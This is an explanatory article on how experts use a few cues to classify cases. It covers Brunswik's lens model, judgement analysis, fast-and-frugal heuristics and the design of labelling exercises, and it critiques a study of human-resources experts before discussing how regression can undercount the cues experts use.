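# Experts' reliance on a few cues when classifying cases

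## What cues are and how a judgement can be built from them

Experts in many fields sort cases into categories. A doctor decides which patients need intensive care, a magistrate which defendants get bail, and a customs officer which travellers to search. Each case usually comes with more information than anyone could comfortably weigh. Psychologists have long asked which parts of it determine the decision, and have often found that only a few do. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, report that statistical models of individual people's judgements contain three pieces of information on average, and that in most studies people leave some of the available information unused.

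### Three ways to label one firm

In an invented example, a bank asks three loan officers, Ines, Karl and Ruth, to label small firms as "risky" or "safe". Each firm is a case, and the category an officer assigns to it is a label. The officers have six cues, or pieces of information, about each firm. Each cue here is a warning sign that is either present or absent.

| Warning sign | Ines's points | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
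|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a loan payment in the past two years | 4 | yes | yes | no |
| Made a loss last year | 3 | no | no | no |
| Owes more than it owns | 3 | no | no | no |
| Gets over half its sales from one customer | 2 | yes | no | yes |
| Is under three years old | 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Changed accountant last year | 1 | no | no | yes |
| Ines's label | | risky (7 points) | safe (4 points) | safe (4 points) |
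| Karl's label | | risky (3 signs) | safe (1 sign) | risky (3 signs) |
| Ruth's label | | risky | risky | safe |

Ines uses a weighted sum with a threshold: she gives each warning sign a number of points, adds them up and calls a firm risky at six points or more. Karl counts the signs and calls a firm risky if it has any three. Ruth checks one sign at a time. If the firm has missed a payment, she labels it risky and stops. If it hasn't, she checks whether it made a loss last year. If it didn't, she labels it safe and stops. If it did, she checks whether it owes more than it owns, and labels it risky if it does and safe if it doesn't.

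All three officers call Firm A risky, and the label doesn't show how they reached that judgement. Firm B and Firm C are more useful because they are diagnostic cases, meaning that the officers' rules predict different labels for them.

Firm B also illustrates the difference between two families of rule. Ines and Karl follow compensatory rules, in which several weaker cues can together outweigh a stronger one. For both of them, Firm B's five clean answers make up for its missed payment. Ruth follows a lexicographic rule, which means she checks cues in a fixed order and bases her decision on the first one that settles the case. Under her rule, good answers on later cues can't make up for the missed payment.

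Researchers call Karl's method "tallying". Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer (2022), in *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics*, define it by the number of yes/no cues and the number that must be positive for a case to fall into the category. Their example is Allan Lichtman's forecasting model for US presidential elections, which has 13 true/false questions and predicts that the party in power will win if at least eight answers favour it. The model correctly predicted the winner in nine of the ten elections from 1984 to 2020.

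Ruth's method also has a real counterpart. In *Simple heuristics*, Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) describe a scheme for sorting heart-attack patients into high and low risk with at most three yes/no questions. One question is whether the patient is older than 62.5 years, and it makes no difference how far above or below that age the patient is. The answer to the first question may be enough to classify the patient. This kind of scheme is called a fast-and-frugal tree, a short sequence of questions in which every question can end the classification.

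A cue weight is how much an expert's labels change when one cue changes and the others stay fixed. For any one warning sign, the other five can combine in 32 ways. In 15 of these, a missed payment changes Ines's label from safe to risky, while a change of accountant does so in three. A change of accountant never changes Ruth's label, so its weight for her is zero.

Cue validity is a fact about firms, and it would be the same if no loan officer had ever looked at the cue. It measures how well the cue predicts the true outcome, here whether the firm repays. Wang and colleagues give a formula for comparisons between two cases:

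$$v = \frac{C}{C + W}$$

The validity of a cue is $C/(C + W)$, where $C$ is the number of correct inferences and $W$ the number of wrong ones, counting only pairs in which the two cases differ on the cue. Suppose a bank pairs firms that defaulted with firms that repaid, and in 100 pairs just one of the two firms had missed an earlier payment. If the firm that missed the payment was the defaulter in 80 of those pairs, the cue's validity is 80/(80 + 20), or 0.8. An expert can give a large weight to a cue that has no validity, or ignore one whose validity is high.

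### What "relying on a few cues" can mean

The idea that experts rely on a few cues contains three separate claims:

- An expert uses only a few of the available cues.
- Experts differ in which cues they use.
- An expert combines cues by a shortcut instead of weighing them.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. Karl looks at all six cues but still takes a shortcut, because he never considers whether a missed payment matters more than a new accountant. An officer who gave points to four cues and none to the other two would ignore part of the file but still weigh the rest. If all of a bank's officers were like Ruth, they would use few cues and take a shortcut, but they would not differ from one another.

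The average of three cues supports the first claim. It is compatible with one-cue decisions, as Dhami and Mumpower say, but it is equally compatible with a person weighing three cues together. Distinguishing between these requires cases like Firm B.

### The lens model and the study of individual policies

Much of this vocabulary goes back to Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who studied perception. He wanted to know how people judge things they cannot observe directly, such as the real size of a distant object. The eye receives a set of clues, including the size of the image on the retina, and each can mislead. Brunswik pictured the situation as a lens. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues point out in *Brunswik's Lens Model* that the idea of the lens came from a colleague, Fritz Heider, although Brunswik usually gets the credit.

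In the picture, the true state of affairs is a point on the left and the person's judgement is a point on the right. The cues stand in a column between them, like a lens. A line runs from the true state to each cue, and its strength is the cue's validity. Another line runs from each cue to the judgement, and its strength shows how much the person uses that cue. Lines also link the cues to one another, because one cue usually carries part of another's information. Young firms, for instance, may also tend to have few customers. This overlap is called cue redundancy. An arc over the top joins the true state to the judgement and represents accuracy, which Brunswik called achievement and researchers usually measure as a correlation.

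In 1955 Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, took the lens model from perception research and applied it to clinical psychologists. Ten of them judged the IQ of 78 patients from four scores on the Rorschach inkblot test, and Hammond compared their judgements with the patients' results on a standard IQ test. The median correlation was 0.47. The best weighted sum of the four scores correlated 0.479 with IQ, so the typical clinician did about as well as a linear formula could with the same scores. When the clinicians also had a record of what the patients had said during the test, the median rose to 0.64.

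Hammond then used the same method, multiple regression, to model each clinician's judgements. Multiple regression finds the weights that bring a weighted sum of the cues as close as possible to a given set of numbers, in this case one clinician's judgements. Hammond fitted each clinician's model on half of the patients and used it to predict that clinician's judgements of the other half. The median correlation between predicted and actual judgements was 0.85. The clinicians differed in the cues they used, with some relying on scores that had no validity and others neglecting valid ones.

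In a second study from Hammond's group, clinicians predicted from psychological tests how patients would respond to surgical anaesthesia. There was no objective outcome to check the predictions against, so the left half of the lens was missing, and Hammond compared the models of two clinicians with each other. Most later research has taken this form, under the names "policy capturing" and "judgement analysis". Researchers collect one person's judgements of many cases, regress them on the cues and treat the result as that person's judgement policy, the stable relation between the cues and the labels. This method can show which cues an expert relies on, but without an outcome it cannot show whether the expert is right to rely on them.

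Brunswik thought that when no single cue is dependable, people should use many cues and rely more on the more valid ones. Adelman, Dhami and Kaufmann (2025), in *Vicarious Mediation and Vicarious Functioning*, qualify this by noting that if two highly valid cues correlate perfectly, one of them is enough, and two people who each pick a different one will be equally accurate. Experts who disagree about which cues matter may therefore still classify cases the same way, and correctly. When cues are less interchangeable, picking the wrong few reduces accuracy.

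### Rules that leave information out

The second tradition starts from the limits of the human mind. In the 1950s the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that people with little time and knowledge cannot work out the best option, so they settle for one that is good enough. From the 1970s Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied mental shortcuts, or heuristics, mostly for the systematic errors they lead to. On this view, an expert who ignores relevant information is making a mistake, though an understandable one.

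*Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) proposed rules that neither look up nor combine all the available information, and that are precise enough to run on a computer. The best known is take-the-best, a lexicographic rule for choosing between two options, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. In their simulations it was at least as accurate as multiple regression, so whether a shortcut reduces accuracy had to be tested rather than assumed. *Heuristic decision making* (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011) defines heuristics as processes that ignore part of the information, and leaves how well each one works to be determined by testing.

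Doctors treating young children for pneumonia want to avoid giving macrolides, a group of antibiotics, to those who do not need them. Katsikopoulos, Pachur and colleagues (2008), in *From Meehl to Fast and Frugal Heuristics (and Back)*, describe a rule that a team of paediatricians devised for this: prescribe macrolides only if the child has had a fever for more than two days and is older than three. The rule identified 72% of the children at high risk of the infection that calls for these drugs. A scoring system that used regression to weight the same two cues identified 75%, so very little was lost by leaving them unweighted. But the paediatricians designed the rule as a tool, and its success is not evidence that doctors reason this way on their own.

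Researchers in this tradition take good judgement to mean using a rule that suits its surroundings, which Wang and colleagues call ecological rationality. A rule that does well where cues are highly redundant may fail where they are not. *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, a study of how chemists choose compounds in drug discovery, lists three conditions under which ignoring information can improve accuracy: redundant cues, outcomes that are hard to predict, and little evidence relative to the number of cues.

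Despite their different methods, researchers in both traditions measure a judgement against what happens in the world, and don't consider it enough for the judgement to be consistent with the expert's others. Gigerenzer and Goldstein also name Brunswik as a source. The two traditions disagree about whether using more of the valid cues is better in itself. Brunswik's standard implies that it generally is, unless the cues duplicate one another. The heuristics researchers treat it as a drawback that is worth accepting in some environments and not in others.

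### Why a good prediction may be a poor description

Even if a model correlates 0.85 with a clinician's judgements of new patients, it does not follow that the clinician is adding up weighted cues. The psychologist Paul Hoffman had already explained why by 1964, when Hammond and two colleagues drew that conclusion, writing that clinicians' inferences were nearly identical to multiple regression "both in function and in content".

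*The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) begins its argument with algebra. Suppose the formula $J = X + Y$ predicts someone's judgements from two cues. As long as the sum is not negative, $J = \sqrt{X^2 + Y^2 + 2XY}$ predicts them equally well, since the expression under the root is $(X + Y)^2$. The first formula is a simple addition and the second uses squares, products and roots, but because their predictions are identical, no number of judgements could show which calculation the person carries out.

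The same thing happens at the invented bank. Suppose a firm gets two points for a missed payment, one for a loss, one for owing more than it owns and none for the other three signs, and is called risky if it has two or more points. This sum reproduces Ruth's labels for all 64 possible firms. An analyst who had only her labels could report that Ruth weighs three cues and adds them up, and would predict every label correctly, even though Ruth does no adding and looks at only one cue for many firms. Wang and colleagues cite a general proof that a weighted sum of yes/no cues makes the same choices as take-the-best if each cue's weight is larger than all the later weights together, as in 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8.

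Hoffman called such models "paramorphic", a term from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, calcium carbonate, but optical tests show that they are different crystals. Aragonite can turn into calcite without any change in composition, and mineralogists call the result a paramorph. Like the chemical formula, a paramorphic model of judgement is correct at its own level but does not describe the underlying structure.

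One of Hoffman's cases shows that a model may predict a person's judgements well without describing how the person made them. A counselling psychologist rated people's sociability from eight personality scores, and gave a detailed account of looking for an overall pattern, treating some scores as pairs that matter only when both are extreme, and paying little attention to scores near the average. Hoffman built a formula to match this account, and its predictions correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings. The predictions of a plain weighted sum correlated 0.91. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, but warned against generalising from a single person. The result shows that the complicated account was not needed to predict the ratings, though by Hoffman's own argument it does not prove that the psychologist was using a weighted sum.

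Researchers continued to disagree about this for decades. According to Katsikopoulos and colleagues, some took the success of linear models as a sign that the thinking itself is linear, while others concluded that people must be doing something quite different from regression. In 1996 Hammond called the earlier emphasis on regression a "sin of commission" and noted that the lens model does not require it. Hogarth and Karelaia (2006), in *On heuristic and linear models of judgment*, cautiously say that a person can be modelled "as if" using a weighted sum. They add that with more than about three cues, people find the arithmetic hard to carry out and fall back on something simpler, which is a reason to doubt that they literally use a weighted sum in such cases.

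Heuristics researchers such as Wang and colleagues present their rules as process models, which specify the order in which a person looks at cues, when the search stops and how the decision follows. This makes the rules easier to refute, because they predict what a person looks at as well as what the person decides. Hoffman's argument still applies to them, however. If the only evidence for a lexicographic rule is that it predicts an expert's labels, the rule is as paramorphic as any regression, meaning that it may not describe how the expert chose those labels.

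An analyst can't always tell which rule an expert used, because different rules often lead to the same choice. Hogarth and Karelaia compared several reasonable rules for choosing the better of two options, including weighted sums, equal weights and take-the-best, and found that they disagreed in only 8 to 30% of the cases examined. In the rest, an expert's choice fits all the rules equally well.

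## Setting up a labelling exercise that can reveal cue use

Past decisions rarely show which cues an expert relied on, because most cases fit several rules equally well. An analyst learns more by designing a set of cases for this purpose and asking the expert to label them. The analyst has to decide which cues to show, how many cases to include, whether to use real or invented cases, which cases to show twice, and whether to ask for reasons.

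### Which cues to show

The analyst first needs to know what information experts normally have. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, suggest interviewing people who do the work, watching them do it, or reading the files of past cases. They use a 1987 study as their model, in which Hammond and colleagues asked 21 highway engineers to judge the safety of 40 roads. Highway safety specialists named ten essential cues, such as lane width. The researchers took eight of these from official records and measured the other two from videotapes. They also had seven years of accident figures for each road, so they could check the judgements against them.

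If a cue that matters is missing, an experienced expert may notice the gap and be unable to judge in the usual way. The analyst may also credit the wrong cue. Suppose a loan officer at the invented bank cares only about a firm's age, but the sheet doesn't give it. Young firms often depend on a single customer, so the officer may treat that dependence as a sign of youth. The analyst will then wrongly report that the officer cares about how dependent a firm is on one customer.

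Each added cue gives the expert more to read and means the analyst needs more cases. In a 1988 guide to judgement analysis, Thomas Stewart advised keeping the number of cues as small as possible. But an exercise that shows four cues can't identify an expert who uses nine. If the aim is to test whether experts rely on only a few cues, the sheet should show clearly more cues than the analyst expects anyone to use, including some that people in the field consider unimportant.

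Several methodologists want researchers to give cues in their original units, such as age in years instead of "young" or "old". A researcher who sorts patients into young and old has chosen the dividing line, and can't discover where the expert would have drawn it. Dhami and colleagues reviewed 143 studies of judgement policies, and in 98 of them the researchers had made up the cases. Only 16 of those 98 presented the cues without interpreting them first.

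If experts assign labels at work, they should assign the same labels in the exercise. Most of the reviewed studies asked for ratings instead, even where the real decision is yes or no. In one of them, doctors rated how likely they were to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. A rating carries more information per case and suits regression, but it doesn't show where the doctor's threshold for prescribing lies.

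### How many cases

A common rule of thumb is at least five cases for every cue, which means at least 30 firms for the bank's six warning signs and at least 55 cases for a file with 11 cues. Aguinis and Bradley (2014), in *Best Practice Recommendations for Designing and Implementing Experimental Vignette Methodology Studies*, repeat this rule and advise erring on the side of more. The typical study reviewed by Dhami and colleagues used about 50 cases, with a range of 4 to 702. Tiredness sets the upper limit. Aguinis and Bradley prefer a single sitting and warn that too many cases will overload people.

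The rule of thumb does not account for how often an expert uses each label. If a loan officer calls one firm in ten risky, 50 firms will yield about five risky ones, which is too few to work out which of six warning signs led to the label. The analyst can add more firms or deliberately include a larger share that look risky. The second option requires fewer firms, but an officer who sees risky firms much more often than usual may start to apply a different standard.

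### Real or constructed cases

Two of the bank's warning signs, that a firm made a loss and that it owes more than it owns, tend to go together in real files. Suppose each sign is present in half of 40 real firms, and the two signs agree in 36 of them. An officer who looks only at losses and one who looks only at debts would then give 36 firms the same label, and the analyst could tell the officers apart only by their labels for the other four. If the analyst invents 40 firms in which the two signs vary independently, the signs will disagree in 20 of them.

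Two signs that agree in 90% of such cases have a correlation of 0.8. In a regression on two cues with correlation $r$, the number of cases needed for a given precision is proportional to $1/(1 - r^2)$. This is about 2.8 when $r = 0.8$, so the analyst would need nearly three times as many real firms as invented ones to separate the two weights with the same precision.

Researchers usually make cues independent with a factorial design, which includes every combination of cue values. Aguinis and Bradley describe a study in which Skarlicki and Turner created 32 job applicants from five characteristics with two values each ($2^5 = 32$). Eleven yes/no cues would produce 2,048 cases, so researchers show only a fraction of them, chosen to keep the cues uncorrelated.

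Varying cues independently produces some absurd cases, such as a 23-year-old employee with 20 years in the job. Aguinis and Bradley advise replacing unrealistic cases with realistic ones, which brings back a little of the correlation between cues. Of the 98 studies with made-up cases, 76 used a factorial design, and Dhami and colleagues found only two of these that had removed the unrealistic combinations.

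Brunswik objected to factorial designs because they break the relationships between cues, as well as producing the occasional impossible case. He thought that people learn from experience which cues go together, and substitute one cue for another when the first is missing or unreliable. This knowledge is useless in a set of cases where the cues are unrelated, and the expert may start judging in some other way. Brunswik therefore wanted researchers to draw cases at random from the situations a person actually meets and separate the cues statistically afterwards, an approach he called representative design. In a 1944 study, an experimenter followed a student over four weeks, stopping her at random moments to ask how big the object in front of her was, until they had covered 180 situations.

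Hammond later proposed a less laborious method in which researchers could invent cases, as long as the values of the cues and the correlations between them matched those in real life. Few researchers have done this; Dhami and colleagues found that only ten of the 98 studies combined their cues in a representative way.

It is not entirely clear whether using representative cases changes the results. Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared policies from representative and unrepresentative cases, and six reported differences. The cleanest comparison is by Moore and Holbrook, who asked 62 business students how likely they were to buy each of 18 made-up cars. The students rated two versions of the cars a month apart, one with unrelated cues and one in which the cues had plausible correlations. Two of the cue weights differed between the versions, but both sets of weights predicted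 the students' ratings of 17 other cars equally well. Olson and colleagues compared the decisions of 19 arbitrators in 32 invented police pay disputes with their decisions in 208 real teachers' disputes, and the cues they could compare had the same order of importance in both.

The number of cues people appear to use can change when real cases replace invented ones. It fell from at least nine to fewer than three when livestock judges went from written descriptions of imaginary pigs to photographs of real ones, but it rose from four to ten when members of the public rated real shopping centres instead of invented ones. Both studies counted statistically significant cues, and that count depends on the number of cases and how strongly the cues overlap, as well as on what people do. On this thin evidence, the most important cue seems fairly likely to be the same for both kinds of case, whereas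 a claim such as "this expert uses three cues" is much more likely to depend on which kind the analyst uses.

A sensible compromise is to use both kinds of case. A random sample of real cases shows how the expert behaves in ordinary work, and a smaller set of constructed or specially selected cases separates cues and rules that are hard to tell apart in the random sample. Rieskamp and Hoffrage did this in a study of how people choose between companies, after finding that the rules they wanted to compare agreed on 92% of predictions for randomly drawn cases.

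### Which cases to repeat

Two loan officers who disagree about ten firms may have different policies, or they may have the same policy and apply it carelessly. If each officer sees each firm once, the analyst can't know which. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, make this precise for people who label data for machine learning. In their model, the label that person $i$ gives to case $j$ on occasion $t$ depends on four things besides the shared meaning of the case:

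- $\beta_j$, how hard the case is for everyone
- $\rho_i$, the person's general tendencies, such as strictness
- $\delta_{ij}$, the person's own stable reading of this particular case
- $\sigma_{ijt}$, passing noise from tiredness or distraction

Experts who weigh cues differently will differ in $\delta_{ij}$. If each person labels each case only once, no analysis can separate $\delta_{ij}$ from the noise, $\sigma_{ijt}$. Showing each person some cases twice makes it possible to estimate the noise.

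The share of repeated cases that get the same label both times is called repeat agreement. It also limits how well any model of the expert can do. Suppose there are two labels, and the expert gives each case its usual label with probability $p$, independently each time. The two labels match with probability

$$p^2 + (1 - p)^2$$

A model that always predicts the expert's usual label for a case is right with probability $p$. If repeat agreement is 71%, $p$ is about 0.82, so even a perfect model of the expert's policy would get only about 82% of the labels right. The limit is lower if the inconsistency is concentrated in some of the cases. If the expert gives those cases either label with equal probability and always gives the rest the same label, the best possible model gets 71%.

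Repeat agreement means little until one knows what random labelling would produce. An officer who calls every firm safe has perfect repeat agreement and uses no cues at all. If an expert assigns labels at random but uses label $k$ for a share $p_k$ of the cases, the expected repeat agreement is

$$\sum_k p_k^2$$

For two equally common labels, the chance level is $0.25 + 0.25$, or 50%. For an expert who calls 80% of firms safe and 20% risky, it is $0.64 + 0.04$, or 68%. The analyst should calculate the chance level separately for each expert, because a strict expert and a lenient one have different ones.

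The four or five repeated cases that Aguinis and Bradley recommend are too few to assess one person. An expert who gives the same label to 80% of repeated cases in the long run will do so on three or fewer out of five about a quarter of the time. The repeated cases should also be a fair sample of the whole set, since repeating only borderline ones will make the expert look less consistent than they usually are.

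The time between repeats also matters. In a review of research on professionals' consistency, Ashton (2000) found that average reliability differed between repeats within one session and repeats days or months later. Within a session, an expert may remember the case and give the same answer. After several months, the expert's policy may have changed. Ashton called knowledge of the subject meagre, and researchers have been slow to add to it. In *A test-retest reliability generalization meta-analysis of judgments via the policy-capturing technique*, Zhu, Tomassetti and colleagues (2021) found that only 164 of 955 studies of judgement policies reported how reliable the judgements were when people repeated them. The average reliability in those 164 studies was 0.78. This is a reliability coefficient, not a percentage of matching labels, so it can't serve as a benchmark for repeat agreement.

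### Whether to ask for reasons

Asking experts which cues decided each label takes little effort, and their answers can be compared with the cue weights estimated from their labels. But asking may change the labels, because an expert who has to justify every decision may give more attention to cues that are easy to put into words. One precaution is to ask for reasons on a random half of the cases and check whether the expert labels the other half in the same way.

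Asking experts for the "main" cues they used encourages a short list, so a short list is weak evidence that they ignored everything else. Asking first for all the cues that made any difference, and then for the most important one, lets experts mention minor cues.

Reasons are most useful if experts write them down while labelling, before they have time to invent a better justification. In a dataset analysed by Chew and colleagues, four annotators recorded whether the second sentence in each of 500 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each answer as they went. Two months later, under blinded conditions, the same annotators judged which of everyone's answers and explanations were valid. The researchers estimated that a typical annotator rejected their own about 7% of the time, with large differences between the four. An answer that its own annotator later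 rejects was probably a slip, so an analyst reconstructing an expert's policy can treat it differently from one the annotator still defends.

### Ten human-resources experts

In *Autoencoders for Strategic Decision Support*, Verboven, Berrevoets and colleagues (2020) ran a labelling exercise that included repeated cases and asked experts for their reasons. They were developing software to pick out unusual employees and employers in the records of a European human-resources company, and they wanted to check its results against expert opinion. The company chose ten people from its consulting division as the experts.

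The records covered 128,820 employees, described by five cues, and 1,864 employers, described by eleven. The researchers ran three outlier-detection programs on these records, then selected cases across the whole range from ordinary to unusual, including some for which the programs gave very different results. The cases were real but not a random sample, and probably included more borderline ones than the experts would normally see.

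The experts labelled each case as normal, an outlier or undecided, and took as long as they liked. They also named the main cues behind their labels, and rated from one to ten how difficult the task was and how relevant their professional experience was to it.

| | Employees | Employers |
|---|---|---|
| Cues shown | 5 | 11 |
| Cases in the series | 49 | 40 |
| Cases shown twice | 9 | 5 |
| Average repeat agreement | 71% | 60% |
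| Least and most consistent expert | 4 and 8 of 9 | 1 and 5 of 5 |
| Average correlation between two experts' labels | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Average difficulty rating | 6.9 | 6.0 |

In the employer task, the tenth cue was the only one that every expert named at least once. Only four experts ever named the eighth. Most experts concentrated on a fairly small set of cues, and the selection varied between experts. Individual experts often named the same cues together.

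Verboven and colleagues conclude that the experts were barely more consistent than chance, that they became less consistent as the number of cues rose, and that they relied on heuristics. All three conclusions are shaky as evidence about how experts use cues, and the researchers concede that the evidence isn't conclusive. The experts clearly did contradict themselves and each other often. That may have been enough for the researchers' practical purpose, since they went on to combine the ten experts' votes instead of trusting any one of them.

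The first depends on a chance level of 50%, which is correct only if there are two labels and an expert uses them equally often. These experts had three labels, and Verboven and colleagues do not report how often they used each one. The answer changes a great deal with the shares:

| Shares of the labels | Repeat agreement from random labelling | Employees (71%) | Employers (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
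| One third each | 33% | 38 points above | 27 points above |
| 60%, 30% and 10% | 46% | 25 points above | 14 points above |
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 21 points above | 10 points above |
| 80% and 20% | 68% | 3 points above | 8 points below |

Without knowing what share of cases received each label, we can't tell how consistent the experts were. If they used "undecided" freely, they were much more consistent than the paper suggests. But if they called four in five cases normal, their labels for employers were no more consistent than random ones.

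The second conclusion rests on the drop from 71% to 60%. Ten experts labelled nine employees twice, which makes 90 pairs of labels, and 64 of the pairs matched. For employers there were 50 pairs, of which 30 matched. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.71 \times 0.29}{90} + \frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{50}} \approx 0.084$$

The gap of 0.11 is about 1.3 standard errors, which chance alone produces fairly often. Even that overstates the evidence, because the calculation treats the 50 employer pairs as independent when they come from only five employers. Two employers who happened to be difficult could account for the whole drop. If the drop is real, the number of cues may still not be the cause, because judging an employer is a different task from judging an employee.

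The paper also suggests that the experts lacked insight into their own performance, because they rated the employer task as easier even though they did worse on it. This interpretation depends on the same uncertain gap.

On each of the 14 repeated cases, at least one expert contradicted themselves. Verboven and colleagues argue from this that the inconsistency wasn't confined to a few hard cases. But with ten experts, at least one contradiction on any given case was almost certain. If each expert had a 71% chance of matching their earlier answer, all ten would match only about 3% of the time. Some of the 14 cases may still have been much harder than others, because the argument treats a case where one expert slipped the same as a case where nine did.

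The scores also don't show that some experts were more consistent than others. If all ten had the same true repeat agreement of 71%, chance would still give their scores out of nine a standard deviation of about 1.4, and the actual figure was 1.3. For employers, the expected and actual figures were both about 1.1. In the employee task, experts who thought their work experience more relevant tended to be more consistent, with a correlation of 0.67. This suggests a real difference, but the evidence is weak with only ten people.

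The conclusion about heuristics has a different weakness. When an expert keeps naming the same cues together, Verboven and colleagues take it as a sign of a shortcut. But one should expect this from any stable policy, whether the expert weighs the cues or goes through them in order. Ines, the loan officer who adds up points, weighs all six signs every time. Her three heaviest are a missed payment, a loss and excessive debts, and if someone asked for her main cues, she might well name those three for firm after firm.

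If anything, a lexicographic rule should make the number of cues an expert names vary from case to case. Ruth, who stops as soon as a sign settles the matter, would name one cue for a firm that had missed a payment and two or three for a firm that hadn't. It would be useful to know how many cues each expert named for each case, and whether that number depended on the values of the cues. Counting the experts who named a cue "at least once" can't show this, because a cue that an expert mentioned once in 40 cases counts the same as one mentioned every time.

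The spread of cue use is more informative. It is evidence that these experts believed they were relying on different but overlapping sets of cues, though it can't show whether they were right. The labels don't help much either, because 40 employers for 11 cues is fewer than four cases per cue, and some of the cues are likely to be correlated in real records.

### What a better version would add

Some of the improvements need no new data. Publishing how often each expert used each label would establish the chance level, and publishing the cues named for each case would show whether the lists varied in length.

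A new exercise with the same experts could start with 60 employers drawn at random from the 1,864, or just over five per cue. To test whether extra cues make people less consistent, the researchers would have to vary the number of cues but not the kind of case, for instance by showing some employers with all 11 cues and others with only five. They would also need more repeats. For an 11-point gap to be twice its standard error, each version would need about 145 repeated pairs, or 15 for each of the ten experts. Some of the repeats should come in a second session a few weeks later, when the experts are less likely to remember their answers.

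The most valuable addition would be pairs of employers that differ in a single cue. The researchers could take a real employer, change one figure to another realistic value, and show the expert both versions at separate points in the exercise. This isolates the cue while keeping the cases almost as familiar as real ones. If an expert calls a cue decisive, changing it should change the label in many of the pairs, while changing a cue the expert never mentions should make little difference.

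The repeated cases would provide the baseline for this test. An expert who gives a repeated case the same label 60% of the time changes the label 40% of the time even when nothing about the employer has changed. If changing a cue altered that expert's label in 45% of pairs, the cue would have had hardly any visible effect. For an expert with 95% repeat agreement, 45% would be strong evidence that the cue matters.

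## Estimating each expert's weights and counting the cues

Once an expert has labelled the cases, the analyst can use regression to estimate how much weight each cue carried. Many researchers also use regression to count cues, treating a cue as unused if its weight is not statistically significant. This is a mistake that tends to undercount the cues experts rely on.

### The model and its weights

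If the expert rated the cases on a scale, the model is

$$Y = b_0 + b_1X_1 + b_2X_2 + \dots + b_kX_k + e$$

$Y$ is the expert's rating of a case, and $X_1$ to $X_k$ are the values of its $k$ cues. Each weight $b_i$ is the change in the predicted rating when cue $i$ rises by one unit and the other cues stay the same. The constant $b_0$ is the predicted rating when every cue is zero, and $e$ is the difference between the actual and predicted ratings, including the effect of the expert's inconsistency. The analyst fits the equation separately for each expert.

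For yes/no labels, the same weighted sum predicts a probability instead of a rating:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1X_1 + b_2X_2 + \dots + b_kX_k$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the expert says yes, and $p/(1-p)$ is the odds. Raising cue $i$ by one unit multiplies the odds by $e^{b_i}$, where $e$ is now the constant, about 2.718. A weight of 0.7 therefore roughly doubles the odds. This raises the probability of a yes from 50% to 67% if the expert was undecided, but only from 95% to 97% if the other cues had already made a yes very likely.

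The size of a weight depends on the units of its cue, so the analyst can't rank cues by their weights alone. In *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026) modelled how 36 intensive-care doctors in Amsterdam decide whether to continue life support. Each doctor judged 25 invented patients described by 12 cues, and chose between continuing, continuing for a one-week trial and withdrawing. In the comparison of continuing with withdrawing, the weight was −1.85 for age and −3.28 for whether the patient would find future disabilities unacceptable. But the patients were aged 40, 55, 70 or 85, and −1.85 is the weight for a single 15-year step. Over all three steps age contributes −5.55, which makes it the most influential cue in the model. An analyst who gives a cue a single weight also assumes that every step counts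 equally. Thoral and colleagues found this was untrue of some cues, but kept the assumption to make the model easier to interpret.

How precisely the analyst can estimate a weight depends on its standard error. Beckstead (2007), in *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis*, uses the standard formula for ratings:

$$SE_{b_i} = \frac{s_Y}{s_{X_i}}\sqrt{\frac{1-R_Y^2}{(1-R_{X_i}^2)(m-k-1)}}$$

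Here $m$ is the number of cases, and $s_Y$ and $s_{X_i}$ are the standard deviations of the ratings and of cue $i$. $R_Y^2$ is the share of the variation in the ratings that the model explains, and $R_{X_i}^2$ is the share of the variation in cue $i$ that the other cues explain. The estimate of a weight is therefore less precise when there are few cases, the expert is inconsistent, or the cue is correlated with other cues.

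Overlap makes the individual weights unstable. If losses and excessive debts have a correlation of 0.8, the errors in their two weights tend to offset each other, so a sample of firms that makes losses look too important will usually make debts look too unimportant. The sum of the two weights is about a quarter more precise than it would be if the signs were unrelated. The analyst may therefore learn that an officer cares a lot about losses and debts together without being able to say which matters more, in which case it is better to report them as a pair.

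### Counting cues by significance

To test a weight, researchers divide it by its standard error, which gives a number called $t$. The weight is significant if a cue with no effect would produce a $t$ that large less than 5% of the time. Beckstead accepts that a significant weight is good evidence that the expert uses the cue, but it is an error to conclude that the expert ignores the cues whose weights are not significant.

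This can go wrong even with perfect data. Suppose Ines, the invented loan officer who adds up points for six warning signs, labels all 64 possible firms without error, and an analyst runs an ordinary regression with "risky" coded as 1 and "safe" as 0. A cue then needs a $t$ of about 2.0 to be significant.

| Warning sign | Ines's points | Weight | $t$ | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a loan payment | 4 | 0.47 | 6.2 | yes |
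| Made a loss | 3 | 0.34 | 4.5 | yes |
| Owes more than it owns | 3 | 0.34 | 4.5 | yes |
| Depends on one customer | 2 | 0.28 | 3.7 | yes |
| Is under three years old | 1 | 0.09 | 1.2 | no |
| Changed accountant | 1 | 0.09 | 1.2 | no |

This test counts four cues for Ines, although she uses all six for every firm. Her labels show this, because three pairs of firms differ only in whether they changed accountant, and she labels the two firms in each pair differently. The test misses this because a straight sum can't reproduce the sharp jump at her six-point threshold, and the regression treats the misfit as noise.

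Logistic regression has a different problem with someone this consistent. Because a weighted sum separates her risky firms from her safe ones perfectly, larger weights always fit better, so the best-fitting weights are infinite. In practice the software stops at some large weights with even larger standard errors. The Wald test, the most common test for logistic models, compares each weight with its standard error, and may find that none of her cues is significant. Beckstead notes that statisticians have known since 1977 that the Wald test can behave strangely, and that some recommend the likelihood-ratio test instead, which compares how well the model fits with and without a given cue.

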